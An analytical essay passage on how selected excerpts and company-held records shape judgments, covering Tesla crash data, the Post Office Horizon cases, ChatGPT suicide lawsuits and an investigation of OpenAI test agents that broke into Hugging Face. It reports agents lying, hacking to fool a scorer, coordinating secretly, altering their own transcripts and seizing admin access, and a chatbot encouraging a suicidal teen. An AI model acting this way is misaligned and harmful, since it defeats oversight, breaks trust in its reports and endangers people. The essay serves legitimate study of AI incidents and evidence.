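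The word "engaged" can also make the automation sound more responsible than it was. In a fatal crash in Saratoga, California, in 2020, Autopilot was on, but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. The car reached about 110 miles an hour, according to InsideEVs. To judge such a crash, people need to know who or what controlled the steering, the accelerator and the brakes at each moment.

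### Data that Tesla said it did not have

In Huang's case, Tesla released log data without its context. In a lawsuit over another crash, Tesla said it did not have the most important data.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was severely injured.

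Within about three minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a collision snapshot to Tesla, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. According to testimony, this was standard practice. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that about two months later, a police investigator, David Riso, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

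Riso also testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated the letter Riso sent to request data, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Electrek argues that the lawyer worded the letter to leave out the snapshot. The testimony is consistent with that, but it does not establish what the lawyer intended or whether he knew the snapshot existed.

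For years, Tesla told Angulo and the Benavides family that it did not have the data. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but that might have started a software update and overwritten the evidence. Both sides instead agreed that the plaintiffs' team could examine a copy of the computer's memory. A hacker working for the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, found the deleted data within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

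The plaintiffs' expert, engineer Alan Moore, also recovered the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's servers and its hash, or digital fingerprint. Electrek reports that Tesla then produced the file itself in May 2025, while facing a hearing on possible sanctions.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. At the trial he told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did." He said Tesla would never have hidden the data, because it helped the company by showing that McGee had time to react. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said so much had gone wrong that it had to be intentional.

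Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's initial failure to produce the data was intentional, which leaves open whether it was. She ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. Smith's argument about motive is fairly weak, because the data also damaged Tesla's case. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres), and planned a path through the place where the couple stood. According to Electrek, the data contained no record of an alert telling McGee to take over, and the car's map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer.

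One engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in its central database, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later statement that the data had been on its servers all along. This confusion might support the claim of clumsiness. But if Tesla can fail to find a file for years while its lawyers are handling requests for it, its statements to other people that it has no data are weak evidence that none exists. As disclosure theory predicts, silence also protects a company with bad news when outsiders do not know what information it holds.

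### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

The verdict doesn't separate the jury's view of Autopilot from its view of how Tesla handled the data. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that Tesla later argued the plaintiffs' lawyers "led the jury astray" with irrelevant evidence suggesting that the company had hidden or lost data. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

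The jury also had evidence that McGee had pressed the accelerator to drive well above the 45-mile-an-hour limit. In the three months he had owned the car, it had disabled Autopilot 23 times because he ignored its warnings, including once during that drive. Both sides could use these log entries without disputing them. Tesla could blame McGee, and the plaintiffs could argue that Tesla's safeguards were too weak because he only had to put the car in park and back into drive to use Autopilot again.

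Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

### What carmakers redact in federal crash reports

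Most crashes never reach a courtroom, so the public depends on the reports NHTSA publishes. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports as of September 2026. In virtually all of them, it also withheld the software version and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of their narratives.

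Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, so its redactions hide most of what companies have told NHTSA about these crashes. Lambert believes Teslas drive more miles with driver assistance than other makers' cars do, and Tesla also learns of many crashes remotely, so its large share of reports does not show that its cars are more dangerous. But NHTSA concluded in 2024 that Tesla's remote data did not fully explain why its crash reports differed from other makers'.

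Tesla redacts nearly everything, so readers can infer almost nothing about a crash from the redaction of its narrative. Tesla would presumably have redacted it whether the driver or the software was at fault. If a company usually published its narratives and withheld only a few, readers would have better reason to be suspicious of those few.

Lambert tries to work around the redactions by matching the city, vehicle, month and time in a report with local news stories about fatal crashes, many of which did not mention driver assistance. His October 2026 article, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, covers a fatal crash in which Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. A match like this can show that the system was on within the reporting window, but not that it caused the crash. The method also works only for crashes that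 the press covered.

Tesla has been more open about its driverless taxis. It was once the only operator that redacted every crash narrative for such vehicles, while rivals such as Waymo published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to judge its progress, according to Electrek. By May 2026 its narratives were public. They suggested that at least two crashes had happened while a person was driving the taxi remotely, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. While the narratives were redacted, readers could not see that something other than the driving software might have caused those crashes. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that a September 2026 report also has a readable narrative, about a taxi that hit a pothole in Dallas.

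This change makes it harder to see why Tesla must withhold nearly every driver-assistance narrative. Some narratives may contain business secrets, but NHTSA tells companies to limit their claims to specific protected information. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps properly claimed material confidential until its chief counsel rules on it, so a broad claim can keep a narrative from the public for as long as the ruling is pending. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allows Tesla's redactions.

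### The Post Office's Horizon records

Angulo and the Benavides family could challenge Tesla because the police had kept the car's computers. Hundreds of people who ran post office branches in Britain had no comparable evidence when a computer system wrongly showed money missing from their accounts.

The system, Horizon, was ordinary accounting software from Fujitsu, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded the money from the branch's sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the records of known faults, so the sub-postmasters had little chance of finding such evidence.

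In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the early version was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

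## Excerpts from chatbot conversations

Anyone can read a chatbot conversation, whereas it takes an expert to interpret a Tesla's log or Horizon's transaction data. Users can usually look back through their own chats too, so the company may not have the only copy. But most people see only excerpts in lawsuits, news stories or screenshots, and these leave out much of what led to the chatbot's reply.

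### What an excerpt leaves out

A chatbot's reply depends on more than the message it answers. The company's software typically combines that message with the company's standing instructions (the system instructions), notes saved from the user's earlier chats (the memory) and the conversation so far. The model generates its reply from all of this, one word or part of a word at a time, selecting partly at random among likely continuations.

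Whether a chatbot's reply was appropriate can depend on earlier turns that an excerpt leaves out. A screenshot might show a user asking whether to stop taking some tablets tonight, and the chatbot answering yes. That answer was correct if the user had already pasted in a letter in which their surgeon told them to stop the night before an operation, but it looks reckless in the screenshot. The missing turns could also make the answer look worse, for example if the user had said that stopping once put them in hospital.

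Users normally can't see the system instructions, which companies change from time to time. Such changes are at issue in the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC wrote for his parents, alleges that OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, replaced that rule in May 2024 with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood", and loosened the rules again in February 2025. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, so the second change came partway through his conversations. If the allegation is right, the same message could have received different replies in January and March 2025.

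The complaint also describes a memory feature that kept personal details from one chat for use in later ones, so even a complete conversation can omit information that shaped a reply. Adam's chats were with GPT-4o, one of many models that OpenAI has offered as ChatGPT, and one model's reply is weak evidence of how another would respond.

Chatbot replies are partly random, so the same text sent twice can produce two different replies, and an excerpt shows only one of them. Readers also need to know how many messages the excerpt was taken from. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. A few quotations from a history that long could be typical or could be the worst replies.

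### Both sides select in the Raine case

Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their complaint quotes several of ChatGPT's replies. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, it urged him not to leave one. It also told him that he did not owe his parents survival, and offered to draft a suicide note.

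OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also cited messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

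Both sides seem to accept that the quoted words are real, but they disagree about what the quotations leave out. OpenAI confirmed that the chat logs were authentic and said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, according to Particle.news' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over Teen’s Suicide as Company Confirms Chats, Tightens Safeguards*. The family acknowledges that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but says that it often did not. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the lawsuit used "selective portions of his chats that require more context".

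OpenAI also released evidence selectively. It put the figure of 100 referrals and some excerpts in a public filing, but gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Reporters could not check how the company had arrived at the figure, or what Adam and the chatbot had written before and after each referral.

### A hundred referrals out of how many?

According to the family's complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI's 100 referrals equal 47% of Adam's mentions, 27% of the flagged messages or 8% of ChatGPT's mentions. The counts do not show which messages the referrals answered, so none of these percentages measures how often ChatGPT referred Adam to help when he needed it.

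The family's numbers are just as hard to interpret. Some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide may come from the referrals that OpenAI counts in its favour, since a reply that gives the number of a suicide prevention line mentions suicide. The number of flagged messages depends on the confidence threshold, so a lawyer could truthfully cite very different totals. According to Tech Policy Press, 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% confidence, and 23 scored above 90%.

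The three histories in the table use invented numbers to show what else the counts leave out. In each, a user sends messages that reveal suicidal thoughts. The chatbot refers him to help 100 times, gives ten harmful replies, and does neither in its other replies.

| History | Messages revealing suicidal thoughts | Referred to help | Harmful replies | Share referred | The last ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
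| A | 125 | 100 | 10 | 80% | All referrals |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | One referral, nine neither |
| C | 125 | 100 | 10 | 80% | All harmful |

A company could say of all three histories that its chatbot "directed the user to help 100 times", and a lawyer could quote the same ten harmful replies from each, so neither would help a reader tell the histories apart. A reader could distinguish A from B by the total number of chances the chatbot had to direct the user to help, since in B it missed nine in ten. Only the order of the replies distinguishes A from C, where the chatbot's safeguards failed at the end, when the danger was probably greatest.

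The table also counts all harmful replies equally. Agreeing that life feels pointless is bad, but helping someone plan a suicide is far worse, and one such reply could outweigh a hundred referrals. A reply that gives a crisis number and then answers a dangerous question belongs in both columns.

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI could not account for Adam's final hours, when the chatbot gave him a "pep talk" and volunteered to draft his suicide note, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. This is a good answer to a count of referrals, because referrals in the winter do not excuse what the chatbot wrote on the last night. But the complaint describes an offer to draft a note five days before Adam died. There may have been two offers, or Edelson may have compressed the timeline, and the full log would show which.

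The referrals may also hurt OpenAI's case. If they were responses to what Adam wrote, the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times, and the conversations continued. But even the full log could not establish whether ChatGPT caused his death, because it doesn't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot. The log is therefore not enough to establish OpenAI's claim that a full reading "shows" ChatGPT was not the cause, and the quotations alone would not be enough to establish the opposite.

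### When only the company has the chats

In the Raine case, both sides have chats to quote from, so each can look for what the other left out. The estate of Suzanne Adams says it cannot do this. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions over months of conversations. In one exchange, according to Dataconomy (2025), ChatGPT suggested that his mother was either conspiring to protect a printer or had been unknowingly conditioned to keep it switched on.

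The estate sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's partner Microsoft in December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the publicly available chats contain no specific conversations about Soelberg killing himself or his mother, and the estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. According to Dataconomy, the estate alleges that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason.

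The public chats are weak evidence about what Soelberg and the chatbot discussed at the end. They may contain no talk of killing because there was none, or because nobody published the conversations that included it. The estate's complaint suggests that OpenAI is withholding conversations because they are damaging. Disclosure theory gives this suspicion only limited support, since a confidentiality agreement could lead a company to withhold harmless chats too. If OpenAI still has the last conversations, it can check which explanation is right, but the estate cannot.

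Both cases are now part of the same proceeding. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, which brought the Adams case, opposed it. Murphy also paused every case until a judge was in place to run the proceeding. During the pause, the parties still had to discuss outstanding disputes about evidence, but they could not ask the court to resolve them. That restriction matters more to the Adams estate than to the Raines, because the estate says it still lacks the record it needs.

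Eight state attorneys general filed further suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share large identical passages and the same counsel. If several of them quote the same chat, that chat is still only one piece of evidence.

### Who controls a dead user's chats

People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and a dead user cannot consent or object to publication. The chats may also contain secrets about living friends and relatives. OpenAI said it filed Adam Raine's transcripts under seal because the material was sensitive.

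However, Adam's parents, who are suing partly on his behalf, chose to keep only a select portion of the transcripts sealed, according to a December 2025 update from OpenAI. The company said it would follow the court's decision. A company's appeal to a dead user's privacy is much weaker when his closest relatives want most of the record made public. Still, parents and children can have conflicting interests, and some teenagers would rather have a court read their messages than have their parents read them.

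In the Adams case, the people asking for the chats represent the user's victim. The same is true in another case, where a court has now ruled on publication. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, which tried to keep her ChatGPT logs sealed.

According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered on 3 December 2026 that the logs be released on 8 December. OpenAI had opposed the release, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that the police had not asked for sealing, that the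 province opposed it, and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

Corley allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of conversations with tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons. This exception is sensible because publishing those conversations could help another attacker, but they are also the ones that would best show how far the chatbot helped. Readers can at least learn from the ruling what kind of material is missing. The plaintiffs had also wanted to redact potential sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor are central to the case.

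She called OpenAI's "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because news coverage had already made many of the chats public. The magazine Mother Jones had described some of them in two articles, one of which quoted several unnamed sources. It reported, for instance, that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. To judge that reply, readers need to know whether Van Rootselaar had asked how to get around the safeguards or ChatGPT had offered the advice unprompted. If the chats had been sealed, the reported excerpts would still have circulated, but readers could not have checked the messages around them.

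In October 2026, OpenAI also asked a court to review an order by British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Its privacy arguments may still be sincere, since a company can object to the scope of an order while caring about its users. But privacy cannot easily explain every refusal, because this order came from a regulator whose job is to protect privacy.

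Courts can sometimes protect users by removing names. In newspapers' lawsuit over OpenAI's training process, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, which a protective order also covers. She refused to reconsider in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). De-identification does little for someone like Adam Raine, because readers would know the chats were his. A large sample of other people's chats could still help in a case like his, by showing how often ChatGPT replied to other people at risk as it did to him.

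Such a sample would also have gaps. The sample in the newspapers' case was 1% of OpenAI's full dataset and excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. If people tend to delete their most painful conversations, a sample that excludes deleted chats would understate how often conversations go wrong.

### Viral screenshots and striking test transcripts

A screenshot on social media usually has the same gaps as a court excerpt, and nobody is required to fill them. The person who posted it may have told the chatbot what to say in an earlier message that was cropped out. Even when the screenshot represents the conversation fairly, readers can learn almost nothing from it about how common such replies are.

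Suppose a chatbot gives a certain alarming reply to a question either once in 1,000 times or once in 100,000 times. If one person asks once and gets that reply, it is strong evidence for the higher rate, because the result is 100 times more probable at that rate. But if a million people each ask once, and anyone who gets the reply posts it, a screenshot is almost certain to appear at either rate. Even at the lower rate, about ten people would get the reply, and the chance that nobody would is less than one in 20,000.

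Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour can make the same mistake. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not want. They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The ape researchers had so many hours of signing to choose from that they could easily find impressive examples, and they did not work out how many would occur by chance.

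The psychologist Herb Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The full record showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. A list of Nim's best moments would have left out both the prompting and the begging.

Summerfield and colleagues find a similar problem in a well-known story about GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by posing as a blind person. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and that a researcher did the web browsing because the model could not. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript,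 so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone hinted that the model should lie.

Percentages are better than anecdotes, but readers also need to know what the researchers counted. One study reported that two models "often" hacked a chess program to avoid losing. Summerfield and colleagues accept the word "often" for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. The study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, though these might have been mistakes.

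Selection does no harm when the claim is only that a behaviour is possible, because one verified case is enough to prove it. Someone looking for the worst that a system can do may not need to know how often it happens. By the reasoning Hempel applied to deductive arguments, one genuine counterexample refutes the claim "this model never does that", however hard the tester had to search. Some researchers limit their claims in this way. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that a study in which a model acted on an insider tip and hid it from its manager called its single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

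Summerfield and colleagues answer that anecdotes can point to a risk, but only repeated tests can establish a tendency. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. A spectator who sees only that call cannot tell whether the player is a cheat or made one mistake. They are right about tendencies, but the replies quoted in the Raine case are still enough to prove that ChatGPT could respond to a suicidal teenager in those ways, however often it also referred him to help. The quoted replies cannot show how often it responded that way to Adam, let alone to other teenagers.

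An excerpt offered as proof that a model can do something also needs to include enough of the transcript to support that claim. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the TaskRabbit story shows that GPT-4 could tell a stranger a plausible lie. Many people took it as proof that the model came up with the deception by itself, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that without the prompts.

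## Company-chosen samples of AI agent transcripts

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. The transcript of a single run can be millions of words long, and an incident can involve more than a thousand runs. Outsiders investigating an incident usually have to work from a sample of the transcripts, and the company usually chooses that sample.

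In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators worked with three sets of transcripts from the incident, each larger than the last, and estimated how much of the activity two of the sets covered. The case is therefore unusually good evidence of how the sample investigators are given can change what they find.

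### The public accounts

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the company could tell an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models had done it, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. It called its findings preliminary but stated without qualification that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database".

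Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were demanding more detail and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July OpenAI added seven points to its post, including that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public and that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune. On 29 July OpenAI announced that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how its models had behaved.

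On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff revealed that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board. Two reports followed on 26 August, one of 37 pages from OpenAI and one of 91 pages from METR and Redwood (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report revealed that the company had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to agents using a message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents, the messages they had exchanged and any code. Hugging Face, by contrast, had published lines of code from the attack.

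The other report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), contradicted the motive that OpenAI had given in July. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Before it began, agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. However, they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues that would help them fool it. (OpenAI was not actually running such a check.)

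In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the author admitted to having repeated the wrong motive since July. OpenAI had written that "all evidence" pointed to models fixated on finding a solution to ExploitGym. According to its later timeline, OpenAI first found signs on 20 July that its agents might be involved, so "all evidence" meant the evidence its staff had examined in about a day. OpenAI had good reason to publish quickly, and it was right that the agents were pursuing a narrow testing goal.

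### Three sets of transcripts

Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the team use its models for free, and that usage was worth about $400,000.

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The team asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 others and, late on the last day, a full copy of the main message board. In a draft submitted on 1 August, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the data was.

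OpenAI later explained that it had assembled this set of about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure or of the vulnerabilities that the agents had exploited. This is a sensible way to find out quickly how a break-in happened, but it favours transcripts that fit what the company already knows about the attack, and it can miss agents that did something else of interest. If someone used this set to estimate what share of the agents on the message board had joined the attack, the figure would probably be too high, because OpenAI had searched for attackers.

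On 3 August METR proposed that OpenAI supply broader data, but offered to proceed without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying the full data would take much longer to reconstruct. METR's team returned on 5 and 6 August to learn more about the transcripts it had. If the work had ended there, the published report would have been based on 285 transcripts.

Instead, OpenAI invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI used a much simpler search, selecting ExploitGym runs by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcripts mentioned the location of the main message board. The total came to about 1,300.

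| Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 | Search for signs of intrusion | No estimate |
| About 285, including the first 80 | Search for signs of intrusion | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| About 1,300, including the first 285 | The earlier set, plus runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

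The simpler search is better evidence for most purposes because it selected agents regardless of whether they had attacked anyone. It included agents that had used the board to cheat in other ways, help each other with their tasks or just ask questions. Readers can also judge a rule like this for themselves and see, for instance, that it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

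### How tracing messages measured the gap

The team could not tell from its transcripts how many others were missing, so it used the message board as a second record of the same events. Some agent must have written each message, so the team could draw messages at random and check whether it had the writer's transcript. If a set includes the writer's transcript for 30 of 100 randomly drawn messages, it probably covers about 30% of what agents wrote on the board. OpenAI's choice of transcripts could not affect which messages were drawn.

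On its second visit, METR drew a sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the Hugging Face attack. It could trace only three of those 15 to their authors, and OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. Three out of 15 is 20%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

OpenAI therefore repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of these to agents in the set. Some searches missed authors who were in the set, so the true figure was slightly higher, roughly 30%.

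The 285 transcripts made up about 22% of the final 1,300. A random draw of 285 would on average have included the agents that wrote about 22% of the messages, so OpenAI's search for signs of intrusion captured the attack only slightly better than chance. A random draw would also have given a fair picture of what the other agents were doing.

On the third visit the team drew another 100 messages, on any subject. The AI tools found the exact point in the transcripts where an agent wrote each of 93 messages, and METR believes they identified which agents wrote six more. Counting all 99, the true share of messages written by agents in the set is very likely above 94%. METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It estimated that the transcripts recorded less of that activity, a little over 90%, because most had small gaps and some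 seemed to stop early.

The estimates of 30% and 90% are not strictly comparable because the first covers only messages about the attack. The method also misses agents that never wrote on the board. Some agents shared files elsewhere, for example through outside services, though METR's scans suggested that these channels carried only a small part of the relevant communication.

### What the fuller set changed

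Because its set included nearly all the message authors, METR could see which agents had written and read each message, and could piece together how hundreds of them had divided up large projects. After the second visit, METR had still been very unsure how sophisticated this cooperation was. It had also mistaken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, for a phase of one of the big projects. On the third visit it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

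The fuller set also led to the discovery that agents had altered parts of over 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR had agreed to examine whether the agents took active steps to conceal their actions, so a report based on the second set would have missed an important part of the answer.

The small number of transcripts in the earlier sets probably does not explain why the team missed the alterations. If agents had altered 7% of all transcripts, a random sample of 80 would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one altered transcript. So either OpenAI's search had mostly missed the agents that made the alterations, or the earlier sets included altered transcripts that nobody had recognised. The team also ran four new kinds of automated search on its third visit, so it may have found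 the alterations partly because it had more time and knew better what to look for.

In the Uber and Cruise cases, people left things out of a record that the machines could not alter. At OpenAI, the agents under investigation had changed parts of the record before anyone selected from it. OpenAI attested that it had given METR unredacted transcripts, and METR saw no evidence otherwise, but OpenAI could vouch only for what its own staff had done to them. METR had a similar worry about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out.

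### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI told METR that the period began when an agent first gained administrator access to the software that later hosted the message board, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's analysis supported the second reason, but checking the first was out of scope.

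Serious events fell outside these dates. According to OpenAI's report, agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 19 July they gained administrator-level control of part of the company's research infrastructure, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the activity in its own systems did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence is consistent with agents having kept a foothold inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had. METR had no transcripts from this later period, so its 90% coverage does not help settle whether they did.

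The public has to rely on OpenAI for information about these events. The two reports came out on the same day, but METR had not seen OpenAI's before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's report also drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. State authorities may learn more. In the week the reports came out, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, according to Axios.

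Even within the agreed dates, METR was to answer only seven questions. Six resembled questions it had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR was not to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. People deciding how dangerous such agents are would want answers to all three questions.

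METR also had no access to the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution for a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant METR could not give the model the same task with different instructions to see whether it behaved differently. That would have been the most direct way to test explanations of the attack.

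The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The time of a log entry can change its meaning, as it did for the hands-on warnings in Walter Huang's Tesla. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power it had, so the team estimated them, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to test the method. METR warns that its published timings may contain small errors.

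Readers of the report can see even less than the team could. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning traces. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotes, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the other passages, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR left out one passage because it was so unsure of the meaning that any paraphrase would have seemed too precise. For the paraphrased passages, readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, and the reasoning traces themselves may not accurately reflect why a model acted.

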